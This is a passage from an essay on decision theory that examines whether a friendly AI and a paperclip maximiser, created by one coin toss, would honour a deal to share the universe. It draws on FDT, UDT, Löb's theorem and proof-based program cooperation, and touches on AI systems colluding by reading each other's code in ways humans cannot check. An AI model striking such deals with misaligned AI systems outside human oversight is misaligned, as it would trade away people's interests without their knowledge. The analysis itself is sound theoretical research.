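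Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better on average. Suppose you know that having children would make you miserable, but you believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So if you follow FDT, you have children and a much worse life than a CDT agent in your position. A reader replied that following FDT still makes you more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

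Demski says UDT does best in a precise sense, which is that a UDT agent gets the highest expected utility as judged by its own prior. That is true, but defenders of other theories can make similar claims. The Bentham's Bulldog post notes that CDT gets you the most utility if you count only what your act causes, and EDT gets you the most if you count what your act is evidence for. Its author thinks FDT may describe useful dispositions, but that this doesn't make the resulting acts rational.

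MacAskill draws a similar distinction when he suggests Global CDT, a theory that uses CDT to judge characters and rules as well as acts. On this theory, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects that Global CDT can't recommend being the sort of person who pays once you know that Nesov's coin has landed tails, because that disposition is useless by then. A supporter of Global CDT can accept both the reason and the conclusion.

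Other critics question whether FDT is defined well enough to give any answer. An FDT agent asks what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output, which is impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, defends FDT against this objection, although he is a causal decision theorist. He suggests asking instead what would happen if the agent's algorithm, whichever one it is, recommended something else. This is possible because the agent might have had a different algorithm. The difficulty remains for an agent that is certain which function it runs. Such certainty is unusual for humans but may not be for AIs that can read their own source code. Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved even then.

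MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be computing the negative of each answer, or the minus sign might mean "positive" in that country. A reader of the Bentham's Bulldog post replied that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

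Neither problem matters much to the mugging. If Omega is reliable, an updateless version of EDT also recommends paying, using only ordinary conditional probabilities.

The dispute continued in 2026. The Bentham's Bulldog post put the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT at zero. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) appeared days later, and its author, who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, asked to be counted as one. That post argues that when predictors respond to what an agent would have done, decision theory starts to turn into game theory. This would explain why a strategy that is good overall can look irrational in an unlucky case, as refusing a blackmailer does. Philosophers had also come close to UDT independently. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of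 FDT, tells you to do what you would have bound yourself to do.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise. Philosophers can keep the word "rational" for acts that are best given what you know, but everyone should still commit, as early as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who made this commitment last year would pay Omega today, and could admit that paying is irrational. The author thinks humans lose little by committing late, because nobody was predicting their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter.

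The friendly AI can't rely on that, because it can only make a commitment after the toss that created it, which is too late. It would have a reason to share only if Alice had already put the commitment into the files, or if UDT is right that an agent should act on a commitment that would have been good to make, even though nobody made it.

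## Does the updateless argument still hold when the two agents want different things?

A friendly AI that follows UDT will share the universe if it believes its policy is correlated with the paperclip maximiser's. It compares policies using its prior, which assigns a probability of one half each to heads and tails.

| What both AIs would do | Humans on heads | Humans on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
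| **Share** | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| **Take everything** | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Sharing has the higher average, so the friendly AI makes the paperclips even though it knows the coin landed heads. A paperclip maximiser that does the same calculation expects 0.60 from sharing and 0.50 from taking everything. One commenter under *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* saw no difference between this and a counterfactual mugging that takes place before the AI exists, provided the AI can prove its counterpart would cooperate.

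In Nesov's mugging, you exist and want the money whichever way the coin lands, and Omega's prediction connects the two outcomes by stipulation. The friendly AI's calculation, by contrast, needs an assumption in place of each of these three conditions.

### What the calculation assumes

The friendly AI needs a prior that gives some probability to its never having run. When Omega asks you for $100, you can think back to before the coin landed, but the friendly AI didn't exist before its coin landed. If its prior already included the fact that it is running, tails would have a probability of zero, and the AI would keep everything while still following UDT.

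It also has to care how humans fare on tails. This doesn't require a tails universe to exist. It's enough that the AI's utility function gives different values to a tails outcome with human cities and one without. An AI that wants humans to flourish, whoever brings it about, has a utility function like that. An AI that wants only a high reward signal for itself doesn't, because nothing the paperclip maximiser did could reward an AI that nobody switched on. Nor does an AI whose concern stops at the world it finds itself in. (An AI that updated on heads, but still cared about what would have happened to humans on tails, could end up sharing as well. It is therefore hard to say how far UDT's verdict here is about beliefs and how far it is about values.)

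Finally, the two choices must be linked. If the friendly AI treats the paperclip maximiser's policy as fixed, it faces the same prisoner's dilemma as in the 40/60 deal, where humans do better by 0.18 if the friendly AI takes everything. So ignoring the result of the toss isn't enough to make an agent share. One commenter under Linsefors' post thought that an FDT agent therefore wouldn't share, because the paperclip maximiser never treats the friendly AI differently based on what the friendly AI does in the other outcome.

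Let *r*, the strength of the link, be the amount by which the friendly AI's sharing raises the probability that the paperclip maximiser would share. Humans give up 0.37 on heads and gain 0.63 × *r* on tails, so sharing benefits them only if *r* is more than 0.58. The paperclip maximiser gives up 0.4 on tails and gains 0.6 × *r* on heads, so *r* must be more than 0.67 for sharing to benefit it. In Nesov's mugging, where the agent risks $100 for $10,000, a link of just over one percentage point would be enough.

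The 40/60 deal is therefore much more fragile than the mugging. With a link of 60 points, the friendly AI would want to share but the paperclip maximiser wouldn't, and a friendly AI that could work this out would have no reason to share either. The 38% split, which gives both sides equal gains, does slightly better because both AIs then need a link of about 62 points. A favour that required less sacrifice would help much more. If vaults of paperclips took away 1% of the universe's value to humans, and the spared cities were worth half of that total value, the friendly AI would need a link of only 2 points.

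### Do the two AIs run the same algorithm?

Alice's files contain the same decision procedure, so the AIs resemble the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma in that respect. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both compute it. They also imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory, which seems encouraging for agents with different goals.

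In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares say that an FDT agent's algorithm takes the agent's probabilities, observations and utility function as inputs, and that copies of the algorithm move in "lock-step" when they receive the same input. Kocurek likewise includes the agent's utility function in the decision situation that the algorithm evaluates. But Alice's AIs feed different utility functions into the algorithm, as well as different news about the coin. One AI's decision therefore doesn't tell you the other's, just as a calculator's answer to one sum doesn't tell you its answer to another.

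On this strict reading, the friendly AI supposes that its algorithm outputs "share" when the input is human values and heads, while the output for paperclips and tails stays the same. The paperclip maximiser's policy is therefore fixed, so the friendly AI takes everything. Treating the utility function as part of the algorithm rather than as an input doesn't help, because the two AIs then run different algorithms.

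UDT handles the agents' different news by choosing one policy that covers both heads and tails. To handle their different goals in the same way, an agent would choose a mapping from goals *and* observations to actions, but it would have to score the mappings by some utility function. Scored by human values, the best mapping is "whatever your goals are, give humans everything". The paperclip maximiser, running the same code, would choose "whatever your goals are, make paperclips". Each AI would have picked a rule for both of them, and neither would follow the other's rule.

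### Leaving the goals out

The link reappears if the AIs decide without considering which goal is their own. Suppose both files contain a routine that takes a description of the two goals and the odds of the toss, and works out whether the AI that runs should keep the deal. Both AIs would give it the same input (human values, paperclips, a fair coin) and get the same answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the reasoning about identical copies to agents in roughly this position. It covers agents whose policies share subroutines, and agents that separately found the same solution to a similar task.

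Each AI still has to decide whether to obey the routine's answer. Humans would do best, with an expected 0.82, if the friendly AI ignored "keep the deal" and the paperclip maximiser obeyed it. If the code that makes this decision also doesn't use the AI's own goal, both AIs obey or both ignore the answer, and each does better if both obey. If the code checks whether obeying serves the AI's goal, it runs on different inputs in the two AIs, so they can again decide differently. An agent decides in order to get what it wants, so its own goal has to enter the decision somewhere.

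Symmetry makes this less worrying. If both sides had square-root returns and the deal were an even split, swapping the words "humans" and "paperclips" would turn the friendly AI's problem into the paperclip maximiser's. A procedure that reasons the same way about any goal would then have to give matching answers, just as it would if "heads" and "tails" were swapped in the symmetric version of the mugging. In the 40/60 deal, the swap changes the problem because only one side has diminishing returns, so a procedure could accept the deal for one goal and reject it for the other without inconsistency. The answers should still match when both sides clearly gain, but that depends on the terms of this particular deal and doesn't follow from the shared code alone.

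### Conditional probabilities instead of logical counterfactuals

The link can also be restored without requiring the two computations to be the same. An agent using FDT considers what would follow if a function had a different output. An agent using an evidential form of UDT needs only the prior probability of each outcome, given that its algorithm chooses a certain policy. The friendly AI can then estimate how likely a paperclip maximiser with a different decision procedure is to share, given that the friendly AI shares. This probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Dai seems to have first thought of UDT this way.

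This version works better for agents that are only similar, because a conditional probability just gets weaker as the similarity decreases. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents with different amounts of computing power will approximate it differently. Strictly speaking, they run different algorithms, so supposing a change in one algorithm's output changes nothing about the other. Levinstein and Soares want FDT agents to cooperate with close approximations of themselves too, but they acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of how similar two algorithms need to be.

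For Alice's files, a link of more than 62 points seems reasonable on the evidential reading. When the friendly AI decides to share, it learns that the procedure in its file chooses sharing after evaluating this argument, and the same procedure would have evaluated the mirror image of the argument on tails. Such a strong link would be much harder to justify with a paperclip maximiser that somebody else had built.

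Supporters of logical counterfactuals can object that this gives up what made FDT attractive. EDT has trouble with the smoking lesion because it judges an act by what the act is evidence for. If outputs for different inputs really are independent, the link between Alice's AIs is also only a correlation, and the friendly AI should disregard it.

Using Kocurek's way of avoiding impossible suppositions, the friendly AI can ask what would happen if its algorithm, *whichever one it is*, recommended taking everything. The most likely explanation would be that Alice had written a different procedure, which she would have put in both files. This links the two AIs' choices, but only while the friendly AI is unsure which procedure it runs.

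### Whichever AI exists ends up with less

Defenders of FDT and UDT usually argue that agents who follow these theories get better results. Yudkowsky and Soares think the main reason to leave the extra $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb's problem is that agents who do so get more utility. Even in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, half of the agents who would pay when asked collect $10,000.

No AI that shares in Alice's problem ever collects anything.

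| Result | AI that runs | Value to that AI if it shares | Value to that AI if it takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | Friendly AI | 0.63 | 1 |
| **Tails** | Paperclip maximiser | 0.60 | 1 |

The friendly AI exists only on heads, and the paperclip maximiser exists only on tails. In both cases, sharing leaves the AI that exists with less of what it wants and benefits the goals of the one that doesn't. The policy is good in the sense that human values do better on average over the two outcomes, but being the kind of AI that shares doesn't make either one more successful.

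Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another test. They say everyone can agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want out of life. But if the coin has landed heads and humans hear that their new superintelligence is the sharing kind, the news is terrible, because 60% of the universe is about to become paperclips. Before the toss it would have been good news, but only because of what it implied about the other file.

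Their arguments from commitment and from the value of information don't transfer easily either. The friendly AI could never have committed itself in advance. It also never had a chance to give something up to avoid learning the result of the toss, because it could infer the result from its own goals as soon as it started running.

### Insurance that arrives too late

In 2017, Armstrong used these differences to object to a very general form of counterfactual cooperation, in which every agent honours an idealised agreement among all the agents that might have existed, and so ignores the fact that it actually exists. He thinks the arguments for this resemble the arguments for FDT only on the surface.

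He starts from the profit motive, which leads a CDT agent to rewrite itself if it expects to meet predictors. If the agent first hears of the counterfactual mugging when Omega announces that the coin has come up tails, it no longer has that motive, because paying isn't profitable, though there may be philosophical arguments for it. Most agents can avoid this situation by rewriting themselves early.

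Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that you had a 50% chance of being born as someone else, with values you find stupid, and asking whether that gives you any reason to serve those values. You couldn't have rewritten yourself before you existed, and even at the earliest moment of your life you wouldn't profit from agreeing. An agent that refuses also has no incentive to change its mind later. This is the biggest difference from Newcomb's problem, in which CDT agents want to stop being CDT agents. Armstrong concludes that humans don't have to accept such deals, and neither do the AIs they build.

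The opportunity to buy ordinary insurance closes in the same way. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes* points out that a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy until lightning strikes the house, and that such deals have to happen "early, or never". The homeowner could have bought a policy before the strike, but the friendly AI never had an early opportunity to make its deal.

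Armstrong allows some exceptions besides the case where the other worlds are real and we care about them. If somebody had simulated both agents before either existed, the simulations could have negotiated and benefited from agreeing. The real agent would still not benefit from honouring the agreement unless it was unsure whether it was one of the simulations. It could also benefit if a large network of agents was committed to enforcing the agreement, but it would then be responding to ordinary rewards and penalties.

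This is a strong objection to the hope that self-interest will lead AIs to cooperate with counterparts that never existed. It is a weaker objection to UDT, because "profitable" here means profitable given that the agent exists, and a UDT agent doesn't judge its policies that way. A UDT agent whose prior dates from before the toss also has no incentive to change, because it would expect to lose by rewriting itself to update. Since both kinds of agent are stable once they exist, stability can't tell us which of them is right.

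### Why wait for a commitment?

Nate Soares thinks that talk of commitments misdescribes theories like FDT. He would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker because, when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He doesn't need to have committed himself to paying, though someone with a worse way of evaluating counterfactuals might need to pretend that they had. Soares thinks that an agent with good counterfactuals gets the right answer whenever it consults them, and that good counterfactuals don't mark one branch of history as the real one.

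If he's right, it doesn't matter that the friendly AI came into existence too late to insure against the coin landing the other way. It only has to compare the outcomes that go with each choice. Sharing looks better, because it goes with humans existing whether the coin lands heads or tails, while taking everything goes with one outcome full of humans and one with none.

But the hitchhiker himself would be dead now if he were the sort of person who didn't pay. If the friendly AI kept everything, its own world would be better, and the world made worse would be one where Alice's coin landed the other way. Soares's reply works only if the AI should count that world, which Armstrong denies. Soares had in mind civilisations that consider the branches of a quantum multiverse, where the other branches may well be real. If Alice's coin was an ordinary one that would have landed heads in nearly every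 branch, the friendly AI has much less reason to count the world where it landed tails.

James Faville defends trade with agents that turn out not to exist in a comment on a dispute about whether this kind of insurance could protect humans from a misaligned AI. He argues that an updateless agent would want such partners because risk-averse agents may offer very good terms, and because having more potential partners lets it be choosier. Resources given to a non-existent partner's cause are often wasted, so the partner has to offer enough to make up for this, as Omega does in counterfactual mugging. Faville expects that many partners could offer enough.

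Suppose the friendly AI had only a 10% chance of being switched on. A paperclip maximiser with linear returns would spare 1% of the universe on tails if the friendly AI would turn more than 9% of it into paperclips on heads, because a 90% chance of losing 1% and a 10% chance of gaining 9% would cancel out for it. If humans valued a share of the universe at its square root, so that the whole was worth 1, their expected gain from tails would be 0.09 and their expected loss from heads only about 0.005.

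Faville also gives a counterargument. People buy insurance to avoid a bad result, so those who need it most may want partners that definitely exist. His argument is also only about what updateless agents would agree to. An AI that updates would keep the 9% even if it thought the terms were good.

### A middleman who hasn't heard

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, found a way for an agent to trade in effect with a counterpart it knows is imaginary, while dealing directly only with agents that might exist. In his example, the agent loses $1 if it pays Omega, and would have received $1,000 if a certain digit of pi had been even instead of odd. A coin flip would work too. Call the agent that has to pay Odd and the agent that would have received the money Even. Odd knows that Even doesn't exist, so Even has nothing to offer it.

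Now suppose there is a third agent, a middleman, who doesn't know the result and gives Odd and Even a 50% chance each of being real. He offers Odd $2 for paying the dollar, and expects $100 from Even in return for arranging it. His expected gain is ½ × $100 − ½ × $2 = $49. Odd makes a $1 profit by paying for the benefit of an agent it knows to be imaginary, and Even would have been $900 better off.

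This gets around Armstrong's objection because the agent that pays receives something real. The middleman takes on the bet that Odd arrived too late to make. However, he has to remain ignorant of whether Even exists, because an updating middleman who learns that Even doesn't exist has no more reason to pay Odd than Odd had to pay Omega.

A similar arrangement could be used in Alice's problem. The humans whose cities the paperclip maximiser would spare on tails would gain from the friendly AI's sharing on heads, so they might reward a middleman who had brought it about. But the middleman would have to compensate the friendly AI for 60% of the universe, and nobody in Linsefors's version of the problem could do that. The idea looks more useful for small favours. Garrabrant mentions a special case in which the middleman is an earlier version of the agent, from before it learned the result, but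 the friendly AI has no earlier version unless Alice counts as one.

### Helping someone who would have helped you

Owen Cotton-Barratt described a more everyday case, which he called counterfactual trade. Suppose Anna can help Ben, and it's easy to imagine their positions reversed. Anna helps the real Ben, and the imagined Ben would have helped the imagined Anna. The trade is between the real Anna and the imagined Ben, and each has to find it natural to think of the other's situation. Cotton-Barratt suggests that such trades could explain the rule of treating others as you'd like them to treat you. They might also explain why people feel weaker obligations to strangers, since it's harder to picture changing places with someone from a distant community.

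One sceptic asked how anybody could trade with a figment of their own imagination. Cotton-Barratt gave two answers. If there is a large multiverse, the figment gives you information about real people elsewhere who are much like the one you imagined. Otherwise, acting as if you were trading with the figment may be a useful rule of thumb for dealing with the real people around you. For example, a friend you help today may be able to help you next year.

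Alice's two AIs suit the scheme in one respect, because each has a very obvious counterpart in the other file on the same computer. Cotton-Barratt's reasons for making the trade fit them less well. If real paperclip maximisers exist elsewhere, the friendly AI is engaged in ordinary acausal trade. If none do, following a rule of thumb has to be justified by its benefits over many occasions, but this toss happened only once. A superintelligence would presumably also notice when the rule had stopped being useful.

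### Agreements nobody made

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about agreements that people would have made without knowing who they would be. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that a moral judgment is a preference you would have if you were equally likely to be anyone affected. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their talents, their class and their idea of a good life. He thought they wouldn't rely on probabilities and would choose principles that made the worst position as good as possible.

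These two approaches would split Alice's universe differently. Somebody with an equal chance of ending up on either side would maximise the sum of the two utilities and so choose the 25% human share, at which humans gain nothing from the deal. Somebody who wanted the worse-off side to do as well as possible would choose the 38% share, which gives each side 0.62. (Rawls was concerned with social institutions and compared people's shares of goods such as income and liberty, so this is only a loose application.)

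A UDT agent knows which side's gains to count, unlike Harsanyi's chooser, so it isn't behind either veil. The friendly AI sets aside how the coin landed, but it still knows that it is on the human side, and it agrees to share only because it expects humans to gain. One can accept UDT and reject Harsanyi's view of morality, or the other way round.

Both kinds of argument face an objection that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised against Rawls in 1973. Suppose that on Monday you didn't know what your painting was worth and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday you discover that it's a masterpiece. A court couldn't fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because you would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin held that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so if we should follow its terms, it must be for some other reason. The friendly AI is in a similar position, because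 it has since learned that the deal it would have agreed to is a bad one for it.

Rawls's defenders can also say that the veil helps us see what is fair. The friendly AI might have that reason too, if human values turn out to include fairness towards agents that never got to exist. But it would then be making paperclips because that was fair, and would need no link between the two AIs. Defenders of UDT have to give a reason that doesn't depend on morality. They say that sharing is part of the policy with the best expected result, and that this is still a reason to share after the toss. Dworkin's example shows that "you would have agreed" isn't an argument by itself, but it won't persuade them to give up their reason, since nobody in the story predicts what the owner would do on Wednesday.

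### How far back should the ignorance reach?

UDT tells an agent to judge policies from its prior but doesn't specify which prior. For the friendly AI, the obvious choice is what Alice believed just before the toss, but the AI never held those beliefs. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that even your own past beliefs have special authority. He draws on time-slice rationality. On this view, you at different times are no more a single decision-maker than you and another person are. You have different evidence at different times, and none of these standpoints is privileged. If a person has no special reason to defer to their own past standpoint, it is even harder to see why an AI should defer to one it never held.

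Paul Christiano, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, called the dispute over updatelessness largely semantic. He thinks people differ mainly over which questions interest them and what they mean by words like "right". This fits part of Alice's case. She can ask which files it would be best to write, the friendly AI can ask what would be best now, and the answers can differ without Alice or the AI being mistaken about the coin. But the friendly AI still has to choose between two uses for 60% of the universe, and clarifying the terms doesn't settle that choice.

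If the friendly AI does look back past the toss, it's not clear why it should stop there. Before Alice wrote the files, she might have given the second one a different goal, such as making staples or minimizing the number of paperclips. If a thousand goals had been equally likely, the friendly AI would give making paperclips a weight of only about one in a thousand, and the possible AI that hates paperclips might cancel even that. If the friendly AI looks back far enough, it arrives at the universal agreement that Armstrong was attacking, in which every agent serves the same mixture of all possible goals. Armstrong wondered how agents could share the prior this would require, and how much effort they would have to spend to avoid dealing with logically impossible agents.

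The link between the two AIs' choices is a better reason than the prior for stopping at the toss. The paperclip maximiser was a finished file with the same decision procedure as the friendly AI, so their choices would arguably match. An AI that Alice might have written in another year would probably have had a different procedure as well as different goals. The friendly AI's decision to share would then be little evidence of what that AI would have done, and with a link much weaker than 58 points, even an updateless friendly AI should turn down the 40/60 deal.

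## How could each agent know that the other would have kept the deal?

Slepnev's comment under *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* described how each AI could check whether the other would keep its side of the 40/60 deal, if each has the other's source code. Let S be the sentence "the friendly AI keeps the deal if and only if the paperclip maximiser keeps it". Each AI keeps the deal if S has a proof of fewer than a million steps, and otherwise takes everything.

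Both AIs find a proof of S, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This may be surprising, because their searches seem circular. The friendly AI shares only if it finds a proof about the paperclip maximiser, whose behaviour depends on whether it finds a proof about the friendly AI. If both searches failed, both AIs would take everything. S would still be true, since both would have done the same thing, but neither would have proved it.

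### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can also prove S.

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove. For example, a consistent system can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it could then prove that 0 = 1. This limit is surprising because everything a sound system proves is true.

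If the statement S, that both AIs keep the deal, has a short enough proof, both AIs will find it and keep the deal, which makes S true. This implication is easy to prove from the AIs' code, so by Löb's theorem S is provable, and both AIs keep the deal.

The theorem itself follows from a sentence that refers to itself. Let B be the sentence "if B is provable, then S is true". (Logicians can construct such sentences in much the same way that programmers write programs that print their own source code.)

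1. Suppose B is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that B is provable.
2. From B and "B is provable", the system can derive S. So if B is provable, S is provable.
3. The AIs' code ensures that if S is provable, S is true.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3, if B is provable, S is true. This is B itself, so the system has now proved B.
5. Since B is provable, S follows from step 4.

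*AI cooperation in practice*, which Slepnev published on the forum's wiki as Cousin it, gives a version that limits the length of each proof. The two programs don't need similar code, and they can use different proof systems and different limits, as long as both systems are strong enough. This matters because Alice's AIs feed different goals into their shared procedure, which left it unclear whether one AI's choice is evidence about the other's. Under Slepnev's rule, each choice depends on the other because of how the programs work.

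### What if one side cheats?

Suppose the paperclip maximiser is programmed to always take everything. If the friendly AI found a proof of S, it would share while the paperclip maximiser didn't, and S would be false. A sound system can't prove a false sentence, so the friendly AI finds no proof and takes everything too.

But S is now true, because both AIs take everything. Commenters on Slepnev's original forum post, also called *AI cooperation in practice*, wondered whether a program could notice this and cooperate after all. Slepnev replied that they were confusing truth with provability. We know the search will fail because we assume the proof system is sound, but the AI can't prove that its own proof system is sound.

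Slepnev's rule can make an AI share when it shouldn't. If the paperclip maximiser would spare 40% for humans whatever the friendly AI did, S would be true exactly when the friendly AI shared. The same argument would then make the friendly AI share, although humans would expect 0.82 if it took everything and 0.63 if it shared. A program called PrudentBot avoids this mistake. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. But if proofs can have at most *k* symbols, one PrudentBot has to prove within that limit that another's search under the same limit would fail, and this may take more than *k* symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that whether two such PrudentBots cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs.

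The outcome also depends on what an AI does when it can't prove what the other will do. Suppose a suspicious program defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and a trusting one cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) left open what happens when these two meet. The 2026 paper answers the question using the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, so the two must make opposite choices. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while the trusting one cooperates. A friendly AI that shared by default could lose out in the same way.

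### Finite computers

A program that searches through all possible proofs will never stop if the one it needs doesn't exist. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) avoids this problem by limiting the length of the proofs searched. Suppose a system can prove that, for every large enough *k*, if some claim has a proof of at most *k* symbols, the claim is true. Then, by Critch's theorem, the claim has a proof of at most *k* symbols for every *k* above some threshold. The claim can mention *k*, which is necessary here because the search limit is part of each AI's code.

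The proof can fit within the limit because it doesn't have to repeat the search. It mainly has to contain the number *k*, which takes only seven digits when the limit is a million. So as the limit increases, the space available grows much faster than the space the proof needs.

Critch's theorem implies that two copies of the suspicious program cooperate once *k* is large enough. The pair is also a program equilibrium, because a designer who switched to a program that defects would face defection in return. This way of cooperating is more robust than CliqueBot's, which requires the two programs to be identical.

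Computers have checked this result. Critch assumed that a proof system can verify a proof with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to the first's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves a weaker bound for a particular proof system, where the second proof's length can grow as the sixteenth power of the first's, and shows that this is enough for the result to hold.

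Nobody has yet calculated a useful value for the threshold. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and says that explicit bounds would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Slepnev guessed that the proof would have a length of about 10,000, so a blind search would have to try about 2^10,000 candidates. One commenter estimated that even a computer the size of the universe could search only up to a length of about 500.

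The AIs would therefore have to find the proof using shortcuts, as mathematicians do. Slepnev pointed out that the argument still holds as long as each AI can see that the other's shortcuts either lead it to cooperate or send it back to the full search. But if the counterpart would cheat, there is no proof to find, and the friendly AI would have to finish the full search before it could take everything. In practice it would need a deadline, and its counterpart would then have to prove that the search with shortcuts succeeds in time.

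### A program that nobody ran

The proof works equally well if one of the programs never runs. A chess program that nobody has started still has a definite reply to each opening move, and one can prove things about that reply from its code. Similarly, S can be about what each file would do if Alice ran it and the coin had landed its way. (Simulating the paperclip maximiser would be different, because the friendly AI would then be running a version of its counterpart.)

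The friendly AI needs to know what was in the other file. If Alice kept it, the AI can read it. If she deleted it, the AI could probably reconstruct it from its own original file, since the two differ only in their goals. The paperclip maximiser could have done the same if the coin had landed tails. An AI whose potential rival came from another laboratory would have much less information about that rival.

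A harder problem is that Alice's files are only seeds. By the time the friendly AI hears about the toss, it may have spent years learning and rewriting itself, and the paperclip maximiser might have done the same on tails. S therefore has to be about what each seed would eventually become. S would be easier to prove if Alice had put the rule in a part of the code that later versions can't change, since the proof could then ignore most of the other code.

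Otherwise, the friendly AI might drop the rule after learning about heads, and a paperclip maximiser that could see only the original file might not notice that this was possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves more generally that if each player can make its program do anything without changing what the other player observes, having some information about each other's code adds no new equilibrium outcomes. In the 40/60 deal, both AIs would then take everything.

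A perfect proof doesn't by itself give the friendly AI a reason to follow Slepnev's rule. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that program equilibrium treats the designers as the rational players and avoids the question of how the programs should reason. After heads, an AI that follows CDT can prove that its counterpart would have shared and still see no reason to share. A UDT agent can learn from the proof that the two policies are linked, but this matters only because the agent is already updateless.

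### How good does the information have to be?

Without a proof, the friendly AI has to rely on the strength of the link, meaning how much its own sharing raises the probability that its counterpart would share. The 40/60 deal requires a link of about 58 percentage points for the friendly AI and 67 for the paperclip maximiser. Confidence that the counterpart would share isn't enough. If the probability is 95% when the friendly AI shares and 90% when it doesn't, the link is only 5 points, so the friendly AI should take everything.

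Each side needs a link greater than what it gives up divided by what it would receive. If the deal gives humans a share *h* either way, the link must exceed (1 − √*h*)/√*h* for the friendly AI and *h*/(1 − *h*) for the paperclip maximiser.

| Human share | Link the friendly AI needs | Link the paperclip maximiser needs |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 83 points | 43 points |
| **35%** | 69 points | 54 points |
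| **38%** | 62 points | 62 points |
| **40%** | 58 points | 67 points |
| **45%** | 49 points | 82 points |

A side that gets a better deal can therefore accept a weaker link, but the other side then needs a stronger one. No constant split works for both sides if the link is less than about 62 points in each direction.

These figures also determine how well the AIs have to predict each other. Suppose the paperclip maximiser would share exactly when it predicts that the friendly AI would, and its predictions are right with probability *a*. The probability that the paperclip maximiser would share is then *a* if the friendly AI shares and 1 − *a* if it doesn't, so the link is 2*a* − 1. The friendly AI should accept the 40/60 deal only if *a* is more than about 79%, and the paperclip maximiser should accept only if the friendly AI's predictions are more than about 83% accurate. In Newcomb's problem,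 where the prize is a thousand times the cost, 50.05% was enough. Each AI's willingness to share depends on how well the *other* can predict it. This is a problem for humans who would like such a deal because, as Nate Soares stresses, they can't yet read an AI's mind.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* tests partial knowledge with eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets a signal that removes some fraction of its uncertainty about which program it faces. It cooperates if the probability it assigns to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full information meets a threshold. When the signals reflected how programs behave and the threshold was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and in simulations where more successful programs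 became more common, every population ended up there. Full cooperation required removing 14% of the uncertainty when the threshold was 50%, and all of it when the threshold was 100%.

The exact thresholds won't apply to Alice's AIs. In that game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3, so a link of only 33 points makes cooperation worthwhile. The 40/60 deal requires a much stronger link. But the result suggests that cooperation could fail completely when information gets only slightly worse.

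### Which deal would they keep?

S refers to one particular deal. If the AIs can't talk, they need a Schelling point, an option that each expects the other to choose because it stands out. One AI might pick the Nash bargaining solution, as Treutlein suggests, while the other picks the split with equal gains. These differ by only about one percentage point, but if each AI's rule covers only its own figure, neither will find a proof and both will take everything.

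Visible code doesn't rule out mutual defection either, and Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms usually end up defecting in such games. The simulated populations in the eight-program experiment always reached cooperation with full information, but the eight programs already included one that cooperates when it finds a proof. A learning algorithm would have to discover such a program.

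The disagreement could be larger, with the friendly AI considering 40% for humans fair and the paperclip maximiser 35%. If each gave what it considered fair, humans would get 40% on heads and 35% on tails, for an expected utility of 0.61, and the paperclip maximiser's expected utility would be 0.625. Both would still gain from the deal. But if the paperclip maximiser considered 10% fair, its expected utility would rise to 0.75, while that of humans would fall to 0.47, which is less than with no deal. An AI that accepts any definition of fairness therefore gives others a reason to adopt a selfish one.

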